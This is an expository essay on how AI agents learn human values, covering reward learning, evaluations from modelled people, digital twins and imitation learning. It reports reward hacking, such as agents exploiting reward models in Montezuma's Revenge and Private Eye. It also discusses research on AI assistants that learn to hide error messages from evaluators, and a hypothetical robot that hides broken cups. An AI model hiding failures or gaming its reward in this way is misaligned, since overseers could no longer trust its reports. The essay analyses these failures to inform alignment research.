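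Regret has its own advantage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain that, as Knox and colleagues noted, an agent can use exact regret scores as rewards and still find the best policy. In the kitchen, these scores are 0 for carrying and washing, −0.9 for waiting at the table, −1 for waiting at the sink and −2 for asking, so the agent washes the cup. But when Knox and colleagues tested learned approximations of such scores on tasks that end, the agents did poorly.

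This could happen in the kitchen example. Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only the differences between scores, so adding 1.5 to every score would fit the teacher's answers just as well. Waiting at the sink would then earn 0.5 at every step, worth 5 in all, while washing would earn 1.5 once. The agent would wait forever, even though every difference between its scores was correct.

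### When a means becomes an end

An agent that mistakes values for rewards treats a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoyed vegetables more or disliked them and ate them for her health. In the first case, a helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

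Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates reward and value when it is a mixture of the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The number β, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, measures how much value has leaked into the reward. The definition also allows a different scale or starting point, neither of which changes the ranking of policies in this setting.

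In the kitchen, waiting at the sink has a true reward of 0 and a value of 9, so its learned reward is 9β. Waiting forever is then worth 90β. Washing has a true reward and a value of 10, so its learned reward is 10 whatever β is. The agent stops washing once 90β is greater than 10, or when β is above about 0.11, so the designers only have to mistake just over a ninth of the value for reward.

The three-state example in Van Roy's lecture notes comes from this work. The states are a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward, here 20. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability, here 1 in 15, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal, and from there it always returns to the common state.

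An agent that keeps moving takes 17 steps on average to complete a round, 15 of them in the common state. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 per round, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays in the common state earns 0 per step, and one that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Values here measure how much better it is to start from one state than another. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.76 and the terminal goal 18.88. Mixing these values into the rewards gives the following results:

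| β | Learned reward per step, staying at the instrumental goal | Learned reward per step, moving on | True reward per step under the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.24 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | −1 |

The agent behaves perfectly until β reaches about 0.126, when its behaviour abruptly becomes the worst possible. This threshold falls as the final reward grows and becomes harder to reach. With a final reward of 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state, it is about 0.011. Marklund and colleagues prove that it can fall below any positive number.

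They also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce the most extreme case, with β equal to 1. Suppose a teacher compares single-step clips that start from the same state, and judges each by its reward plus the value of the state it ends in. The reward in this setting depends only on the state, so both clips start with the same reward and differ only in the values of their end states. A learner that assumes she is adding up rewards attributes this whole difference to reward. With enough comparisons, the reward it learns is exactly her value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the common state, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal for any final reward above about 1.08. With longer clips, the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value.

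The theorems about bad behaviour cover only this small example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can rarely collect a high reward but can easily return to a state that has a high value and a low reward. The kitchen meets both conditions, because washing ends the task and the agent can wait any number of times. They also accept that a learned reward function in a real system is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

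Designers have caused similar failures with rewards they wrote themselves. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for getting closer to its goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward without completing the task. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check locks again and again. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute at first, then for longer. A system that has learned to value the first minute for its own sake could repeat that exercise forever, especially since curing the patient would end its reward.

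### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known example from a trained system is an agent, described by Marklund and colleagues, that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Van Roy attributes the example to Christiano and colleagues, while Marklund and colleagues attribute it to Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The second attribution is almost certainly correct, because Ibarz and colleagues added Montezuma's Revenge and two other games to those in the earlier experiments.

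Ibarz and colleagues trained agents from recordings of an expert's play and from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. New comparisons normally kept arriving during training, but in a separate test they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. In the games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score fell sharply. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent in Private Eye moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

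This is weaker evidence about people than it first appears, because in most of the experiments the comparisons came from a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score. The frozen models probably came from those runs, since Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs for each game and had only one run with human labels. The scoring program does not look ahead, so the network might have rewarded the top of the ladder because clips in which the agent scores also include the moments just before, and comparing whole clips doesn't show which moment earned the points.

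The experiments with human labels are better evidence that people look ahead. Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting reward models contained "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Human labels led to clearly worse results than the program's labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They led to better results only in Beamrider, probably because rewarding progress helped the agent there. Looking ahead does not explain the whole difference in Montezuma's Revenge. People also penalised the character's death in that game, which the game score does not, and small labelling errors did a lot of damage.

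Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. When new comparisons arrived during training, annotators could mark down a bad strategy soon after it appeared.

### An agent with different abilities

The owner's ratings can mislead an agent whose abilities differ from hers, even if designers avoid all these failures by reading the ratings as values and having the agent take the action with the highest one. Suppose the agent is a robot that breaks half the cups it washes. Washing a cup then earns 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of 0, while asking somebody else to wash it still earns 8. But in the table copied from the owner, washing has a value of 10 and asking has a value of 8, so the robot washes the cup itself.

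| Action at the sink | The owner's value | The robot's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Wash | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 |
| Ask | 8 | 8 |

Her rating of 10 is correct for her, because she never breaks a cup. Copying her ratings can also make a robot too cautious. If she had unsteady hands and broke half the cups, she would rate washing at 0 and asking at 8, and a robot with a perfect grip that copied those ratings would ask when it didn't need to. Values combine what someone wants with what she can do, and the table does not list the two separately.

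A copied reward function separates how good an outcome is from how likely the agent is to reach it, provided that the rewards are for outcomes instead of actions. If the designers recorded 10 for the act of washing, the robot would still wash the cup itself. They need to record 10 for a cup the agent has washed, 8 for one somebody else has washed and −10 for a broken one. The robot can then combine these rewards with its own chance of breaking a cup and work out that it should ask somebody else to wash it.

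The reward function also has to cover outcomes that the owner never causes. If the designers leave out the −10 for a broken cup, the robot treats breakage as worth 0. It then calculates a value of 5 for washing and still asks, but only because it is so clumsy. A robot that breaks 15% of cups would calculate 8.5 and wash without asking, although the correct value is 7 and it should ask. The omission leads to the wrong choice for any robot that breaks between 10% and 20% of cups. Watching the owner would not reveal the omission, because she has never broken a cup.

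### What the teacher believes about the agent

The owner could instead rate washing by what she expects the robot to achieve. If she knows it breaks half the cups, she would give 0 for washing, 7.2 for waiting and 8 for asking, and the robot could safely use her ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies such beliefs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains agents on people's judgments. Its model resembles regret, but the teacher compares each action with how she imagines the agent will behave, which may be far from perfect.

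For example, a car might have to choose between a short road along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to prefer it and then steers imperfectly may go over the edge. In a simpler version, a safe action leads to a reward of 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice between winning 10 and losing 10. A teacher who imagines a perfect agent rates the risky action at 10, but an agent that makes the wrong second choice 60% of the time will average −2. A teacher who underestimates the agent makes the opposite mistake and steers a good agent away from a reward of 10.

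Dandekar and colleagues argue that the teacher should have in mind the best policy that training on her comparisons could produce. They prove, in an idealised setting, that if her estimate for one action is off by some amount, the trained policy loses at most that amount divided by one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 could lead to a loss of up to 10.

One test of the idea used a simulated grid with two cliffs, agents that moved at random a fixed share of the time, and artificial teachers that each assumed some value for that share. The teacher that assumed the correct share did best when the true share was 0%, 30% or 50%. But even in this small simulation, the correct assumption did not always give the best result. When the true share was 10%, the teacher that assumed a perfect agent got an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the teacher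 that assumed the correct share.

Their study with people used videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen safe driving did. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video.

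The analysis included 138 of the 259 participants and counted only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. The others were excluded mostly for failing checks on attention and data quality. The study makes it likely that beliefs about an agent can influence comparisons, but it is weaker evidence of how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's limits, or showing them its latest behaviour during training. Either would help the cup's owner rate the clumsy robot, but her ratings would be accurate only for the robot as it is now. If it improved until it broke only one cup in 100, washing would be worth 9.8, but a robot following the table would still ask. She would have to rate the actions again each time its skills changed, while a reward function for clean and broken cups could stay the same.

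### What the teacher cannot see

A teacher may also misjudge what an agent did because she sees only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from its user. When the user sees no error, she cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the message. If she is not suspicious enough, she prefers a log with no errors, and the assistant learns to hide them.

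The clumsy robot could learn to do the same. Suppose the owner sees only that the sink is empty, and is 95% sure that the cup is clean in the cupboard and not in pieces in the bin. She rates an empty sink at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. A robot that throws away the pieces gets 9 whether the cup survives or not, which beats the 8 for asking, though the true average is still 0. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent scores better because the person overestimates its results more than she would overestimate the results of the best behavior.

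Too much suspicion causes a different problem. An owner who thinks an empty sink is equally likely to mean a clean cup or a broken one rates it 0. A robot that never breaks anything could improve its rating by waiting for her to come and watch, but the delay lowers the true value from 10 to 9. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent gives up something the person wants in order to correct her low opinion of its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

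They prove that whenever such ratings favour a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the favoured policy has at least one of these two faults. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees. It does not predict how often either fault will occur.

Designers who know what the teacher believes the agent did can correct for her mistakes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating her feedback as a judgment of what she thinks happened. They mention an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval was misleading about what the hand had done, but it was still useful evidence that grasping the ball is good.

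Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four small simulations based on software installation. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training with the correct model of the person's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the right answer.

The same uncertainty can arise in the kitchen even if the designers know that the owner is 95% sure an empty sink means a clean cup. Her rating of 9 for an empty sink fits a reward of 10 for a clean cup and −10 for a hidden broken one, but it also fits 9 for each, or 8.5 for a clean cup and 18.5 for a hidden broken one. The designers could not distinguish these possibilities by collecting more ratings of empty sinks, and the last one would give the robot a reason to break cups and hide the pieces.

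The owner's rating of a broken cup she can see would help only if the designers assume that a broken cup is no better when its pieces are hidden. Lang and Forré offer a way to justify this assumption by suggesting that people judge behaviour by a limited number of features, such as whether a cup is broken, rather than by the complete history of what happened. If the owner thinks this way, her rating of visible pieces also applies to pieces in the bin. The designers would still have to find out which features she uses, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of them.

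## Obtaining evaluations without asking for each one

The designers could stop interviewing the cup's owner if they had a model that predicted her evaluation of any state-action pair, including those she has never considered. A rule fitted to a few hundred of her ratings is a small model of this kind, but a larger one could also learn from her conversations, her life story and the behaviour of other people. This is probably the strongest proposal for rescuing direct transfer.

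### Questioning modelled people

Hibbard worked out such a scheme in detail, starting from evidence that people cannot accurately write down their own values. In one experiment he describes, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they preferred the photograph they had been handed. Hibbard compares the problem to translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs that followed linguists' rules.

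Learning human values this way requires a powerful AI system, which may not be safe until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore divides the work between two agents. The first watches people and builds a model of the world, including the people in it, but does not act. It learns from interactions provided by many separate assistants, each of which talks with only one person. The second agent acts in the world and gets its values by questioning the modelled people.

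For each possible future, the second agent asks a modelled person to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1. The model is probabilistic, so the same question can produce different answers, and the agent averages them:

value = sum of (probability of each answer × its rating) / total probability of an answer

Suppose the modelled owner, when asked about a clean cup, answers 1 with 60% probability and 0.7 with 30% probability, and otherwise fails to answer in time. The value is then (0.6 + 0.21) / 0.9 = 0.9.

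In this version, the agent could raise its ratings by changing the people who give them. Hibbard's remedy is to have a model of each person as she is now explore a simulation of the future and rate it. The agent then gains nothing by making her future self easier to please. It would still update the models periodically, because Hibbard thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to outdated values.

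Hibbard also averages the ratings across everyone, both to balance their interests and to smooth out individual inconsistencies. His agent then adds up the ratings over time, so it will again wait at the sink forever if the modelled owner rates a dirty cup highly because the cup will soon be clean.

Sezener objects, in a passage Turchin and Denkenberger quote, that what modelled people say they value can differ from what they value. A better model would not remove this problem. A perfect model of a man in the photograph experiment would defend the picture he had rejected, and a perfect model of a student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments would overprice the riskier bet. Hibbard points out that his modelled people rate many particular futures, which real people might never think of when writing down their values. This deals with the number of questions, but the ratings are still only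 what the modelled people say they value.

### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the Atari experiments with human comparisons, proposed an agent that predicts ratings of actions instead of futures. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action "if he considered it at length" (quoted by Turchin and Denkenberger) and takes the action with the highest expected rating. At the sink, the robot would predict the owner's considered ratings of washing, waiting and asking. This is very close to direct transfer, except that the agent uses predictions instead of the table.

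Christiano's approval-directed agents can avoid the problem of a change of agent, because the overseer can allow for the robot's clumsiness. His Arbital essay *Abstract approval-direction* argues that the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. For example, if one of two boxes contains a diamond, she can approve of opening the box more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence, without finding out which one does. By contrast, judging whole futures could require her to become far wiser than anyone is today.

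The essay also points out that this design does not require a utility function to represent the overseer's values. But the agent still compares the ratings it predicts she will give, and their size affects its choice. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. To prevent this, she would have to give the detour about 0.99 even when the bridge is sound. She therefore has to supply finely graded numbers, a task Tesauro found unnatural for backgammon experts.

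One objection is that the agent cannot exceed the overseer's judgment. In chess, it would play moves that she thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepts that the quality of the agent's decisions depends on whichever is less able, the agent or the overseer. But he argues that other approval-directed agents could help her judge, and that as the team improved, it could oversee more capable agents.

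The essay leaves open whether a limited period of reflection, such as a week working with AI assistants, would inform her well enough. Even if it did, she might have formed her verdict on mending her grandmother's cup only during that week, with machines choosing much of what she read. Christiano also worries that very long reflection could change a person's priorities, and he considers a few hours of thought under normal conditions safer.

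Another objection is that feedback on single decisions is hard to get, while evidence about what people want and what actions lead to is plentiful. Christiano replies that the agent can use this other evidence to predict approval. He imagines a person trying to please alien overseers, who could watch the aliens, work out what they seem to want and help them get it. The person would need only a few evaluations from the aliens to confirm that they approve. An approval-directed agent could do the same, but would depart from its inferred goals wherever it expected the overseer to object.

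This answers the complaint about the number of ratings well, but the agent now depends on inferring goals correctly. A few verdicts on ordinary dishes also wouldn't reveal a wrong prediction about thin glass in boiling water.

Christiano expects mistakes to be fairly mild, since an overseer who rates carelessly would get a careless agent rather than one that works against her. More seriously, an agent searching for highly rated actions could find ones whose descriptions distort her judgment, a possibility Arbital also lists. Some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

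### How well models predict individuals

Both proposals need an accurate model of a person, and large language models can now provide a rough one. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and told it to imitate the participant. The participants and their simulations both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and behaviour, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

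The repeat is needed because people do not always give the same answers. The model's score is the share of answers it matches divided by the share that people repeat. In the original study, these shares averaged 68.85% and 81.25%, which gives a score of about 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this is not a rate of agreement, since the simulations got almost a third of the answers wrong.

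A score can also exceed 100%. If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise, her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time. A model that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time, so its score is 90/82, or about 110%.

We also need to know how well a model would do without any information about the person. Park and colleagues reported these results in a later version of the study, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5. The last column divides each figure by the participants' own consistency.

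| Source of the answers | Matches with the participant's answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A method that ignores individual differences already scores 75%. The interview closes half of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency, and adding surveys closes about two-thirds. This is still a large gain for little effort. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and simulations given only a fifth of the transcript matched 67.1% of answers.

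The simulations did worse at predicting choices with real money. In five economic games, including one where a player decides how much to give someone else, the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest, in a point close to Sezener's objection, that interviews may show the values people express without showing how they act on them under different incentives.

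Researchers often call a model of a particular person a digital twin. The widely used dataset Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each participant. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it covers 2,058 Americans and includes personality and cognitive tests and questions about economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic twins predict answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which participants match their own earlier answers, but reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

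*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much less favourable results from comparing people with their twins across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms. Each twin drew on more than 500 of the person's earlier answers, but the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without that information. Their answers correlated with the person's own at 0.20 on average, and a correlation of that size accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

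These results are compatible with high accuracy scores, because when most people give similar answers, a model can match many of them without learning how any one person differs. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in personality predictions, where many models stayed close to what is typical of people. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only in some cases. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues more broadly that richer descriptions do not make simulations faithful to individuals.

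The newer results from Park and colleagues count against that broad claim, at least for surveys. A simulation built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61%. With the interview and surveys added, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. For copying a person's values, this comparison is more useful than overall accuracy, because designers who only wanted typical answers could get them from an ordinary survey. The newer language model may explain part of the improvement over earlier twins.

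### What a perfect model would return

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and could predict every answer the cup's owner would give. At 1,000 predictions a second, the 10,485,760 evaluations for the 20-feature kitchen would take just under three hours. The agent would not need the whole table, since it could request ten ratings each time it reached a new state. This would remove most of the burden on the teacher.

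The gaps are harder to remove. The model would return one number for mending her grandmother's cup and another for leaving it cracked, and the agent would act on the higher one even if she were undecided. To avoid this, designers would have to let the model output "undecided" and check that it did so when she would. Language models did badly at a similar task in the kidney experiments.

A designer who sees only the answers from a present simulation also cannot tell which ones are based on what the person said. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. The simulations still answered the other half, but had to rely on something else, such as what similar people tend to think.

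A perfect model would also reproduce the owner's contradictions, so what the agent does could still depend on how a question about rinsing glasses is worded.

Existing models may instead hide some of a person's contradictions. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that digital twins answered in a more deliberate style than the people they represented. Park and colleagues found that simulated attitudes were too consistent. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among participants, but 0.38 in the simulations with the most information and 0.57 in those with only demographic facts. An agent might find the more consistent answers easier to use, but the model produced them by replacing some of the participants' unresolved contradictions with its own predictions.

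An accurate model that is easy to query could still help a person resolve contradictions in her valuations. Designers could ask the model every important question in several wordings, then show her only the conflicting answers. She would decide which to keep, and the agent would receive her revised valuations.

The ratings suit a different agent only if the designers describe that agent in their questions. Hibbard's scheme does not need this description, because the modelled person rates outcomes and the agent works out how likely they are.

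### Reading values from the brain

If people's reports differ from their values, designers might try to measure the values directly. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a survey by Luke Muehlhauser that drew on more than a dozen studies. He concluded that primate brains, including human ones, represent the value of different goods and actions on a common scale. The studies found this representation in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, and in the striatum, deep inside it. Muehlhauser and Helm add that the firing rates of particular neurons represent the expected value of each action being considered.

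This gives some support to direct transfer, because it suggests that the brain assigns something like a number to an option before anyone asks for one. But designers could not read out the whole table at once, because the signals concern the actions a person is considering at that moment. They would still have to show the owner each situation, and they would need repeated measurements because firing rates vary randomly. The brain areas that make the choice also rescale the values to increase the differences between the available options, so a reading from those areas depends partly on the other options.

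Recordings also would not settle which of the brain's systems should count when they disagree. Slightly stronger activity for the mended cup would not prove that the owner prefers it, any more than slightly different scores would. A signal for washing the cup presumably reflects her own steady hands, so it would mislead the clumsy robot. The recordings may be more useful as extra evidence for a model that predicts her choices, although Muehlhauser and Helm's account relies on research from about 2010 and earlier.

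In Sotala's theory of what designers should look for, human values are concepts that people have come to associate with rewards, and the feelings attached to these concepts encode at least part of the brain's value function. Someone who fears snakes may refuse to visit a zoo, then become anxious about being invited to one, and later avoid situations where an invitation might come up. Reinforcement learning agents similarly pass the value of a state back to the states that lead to it.

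A machine could use this theory to map what a person finds rewarding, then the concepts and feelings that have grown out of those rewards. The map could be much smaller than a table of states, and it might help the machine apply old values to new situations. Sotala's example is American law, which traditionally let landowners control everything above their land. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that knew only the old rule would have forbidden the flights, but one that understood why people wanted to control their land could see that flights overhead did little to threaten that control.

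The snake example also shows why copying these feelings could be a mistake. The person might be glad to lose her fear of zoo invitations, but an agent that copied the fear would decline the invitations for her. Sotala distinguishes values that would survive the loss of the original reward from those that would fade, but the agent would have to find out which kind each value is.

When a person's values conflict, Sotala suggests that the machine could predict how she would resolve the conflict if she considered it from different perspectives, but he notes that the order in which she considered her dilemmas could change the result. He also says that he has not yet examined the neuroscientific evidence in depth, that the brain may contain several reinforcement learning systems, and that his theory is not yet specific enough to produce new, testable predictions.

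## Copying what a person does

Imitation learning does not require any valuations from the cup's owner. Designers record the state of her kitchen at each step, together with the action she takes, and train a policy to predict the action from the state. The agent then observes the kitchen, predicts what she would probably do, and does it. The simplest version, called behavioural cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, like identifying what a photograph shows.

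Copying what a person does deals with much of the size premise. The kitchen with 20 features has more than a million states, but the owner visits only a small share of them. If washing up takes her 100 steps, filming her for 50 evenings yields 5,000 examples and takes none of her time. She also never has to give anything a numerical value. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that advising an agent on its actions has a similar advantage, since a person may find this easier than expressing conflicting objectives as rewards.

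A policy can represent contradictory choices because it stores the probability of each action in each state separately. An imitator can copy even Tversky's participant, whose majority choices formed a cycle, by making each choice as often as he did. In the same way, the agent copies the owner at the sink by washing, waiting and asking as often as the owner does there.

Imitation hides the gaps in a person's values but doesn't remove them. The owner may have no settled view on mending her grandmother's cup, but if she eventually mends it, the recording looks the same as if she had been certain. An imitator trained on that recording will mend the next such cup without asking her.

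The difference between the robot and its owner is as much of a problem as before. The clumsy robot will copy the owner and wash every cup itself when it should ask somebody else to do it.

### How small errors grow

The main technical problem with imitation is that the agent's actions determine which states it encounters next. Suppose it sets a cup down too close to the counter's edge. The owner never does this, so the recordings contain no example of what to do next. The agent has to guess, and a bad guess can lead to a state even less like those in the recordings.

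Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the agent picks a different action from the teacher's in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits. Over a task of *T* steps, called the horizon:

extra cost ≤ ε × T²

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The total loss over 100 steps can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

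Whether the damage gets nearly that bad depends on whether the agent can recover from a slip. If a single slip spoils every later step, an agent that slips 1% of the time has a 63% chance of slipping at some point in 100 steps, and it loses about 37 steps on average. In a 10-step task it loses only about half a step, so making the task ten times as long multiplies the loss by about 70. If the agent recovers after each slip and loses only one step, it loses one step in 100 on average.

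The bound can also look worse than it is because it holds the error rate fixed, even though a longer task gives the designers more examples per recording. Suppose 20 recordings of a 100-step task produce an error rate of 1%, and the error rate halves whenever the number of examples doubles. Then 20 recordings of a 200-step task reduce it to 0.5%, and the bound becomes 0.005 × 40,000 = 200. That is twice the bound for the 100-step task, whereas a fixed error rate would have quadrupled it. This argument holds only if the same rule applies throughout the task, so that examples from one step help with the others.

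### Asking the teacher to correct the learner

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a repair called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. The teacher does the task, and the designers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner does the task with that policy and reaches states of its own, including bad ones.
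3. The teacher says what she would have done in each of those states.
4. The designers add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

The guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove is roughly:

extra cost ≤ u × ε × T

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If she can correct any mistake within five steps, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 5. If a mistake cannot be undone, such as breaking a cup, *u* can be as large as the horizon and the limit returns to 100. An error rate of 1% may also be harder to achieve than before, because the learner reaches awkward states that the teacher would have avoided.

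One test of DAgger used a racing game, with a person as the teacher and a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. A policy trained only on the person's driving did not improve with more recordings, because the laps were all very similar and none included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

In a second test, the teacher was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. almost perfectly. Its imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped well before it reached one and so never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. A very good teacher can therefore provide few examples of how to recover from mistakes. Similarly, the cup's owner has never had to deal with a broken cup, so her behavior doesn't show an agent what to do with one.

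DAgger requires some of the work that imitation was supposed to save. Each round of the racing game needed about 1,000 labels, so 15 rounds needed about 15,000. The game took five steering commands a second, so this is about 50 minutes of driving, which is not much work for one track. In a kitchen, the labels may be harder to provide. If the robot has poured boiling water over a pile of thin glasses, the owner has to say what she would do in a situation she would never have got into, and she may well have no settled answer.

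### Imitation on a large scale

Language model training begins with imitation, which doesn't require anyone to rate how good a sentence is. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the model imitates the people who wrote the text. Developers usually then train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers that people write to sample requests.

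Errors could also build up in text, because a model writing a long answer is continuing its own words. Ross and colleagues mention Matti Kääriäinen's worst-case example of predicting a sequence one item at a time. By his formula, a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item makes about 29 mistakes over 100 items when it relies on its own output. Errors build up less in ordinary text, because a writer can continue sensibly after an odd word.

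A language model imitates millions of writers, so it copies no particular person's values. Centaur is more relevant because it was trained on people's recorded choices. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Nature, 2025). They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language and trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict what each participant did next. The training took about five days on one graphics processor and changed only small parts added to the original model, equal to 0.15% of its size.

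They measured success by the probability a model assigned to the choice a person actually made. The table converts their scores into typical probabilities (geometric means).

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options in place of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
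| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | not tested |

In the first test, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The later rows show how well it did on tasks that differed from its training data. The new story made only a small change, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. The training data contained no task with exactly three slot machines, though it did contain tasks with more. Logical reasoning was a new field, but the result there is less impressive than the improvement over Llama suggests. The questions came from a law school admission test, and if they kept that test's usual five answers, giving every answer equal odds would have scored 20%. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also reports good predictions in six other kinds of experiment absent from training, including moral decisions and economic games.

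### Predicting a person and acting alone

In these tests Centaur always saw what the participant had really done up to that point, whereas an agent in a kitchen would have to continue from its own earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters with a simple model of a gambler. One of two slot machines pays out more often, and halfway through the game the payout rates swap. A model that usually repeats the gambler's last choice will predict nearly every choice correctly, missing only the gambler's switch to the other machine. When the model plays on its own, it tends to stay with the same machine after the swap.

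Centaur behaved a little like this. When it played such a game by itself, it responded weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting choices in this game but adapted more naturally when it played alone. The benchmark for this game was choices generated by a standard learning model, not by people. Centaur was compared with people on a card-sorting test it had not trained on, and it made far more errors than they did, both in noticing that a rule had changed and in sticking to the right one.

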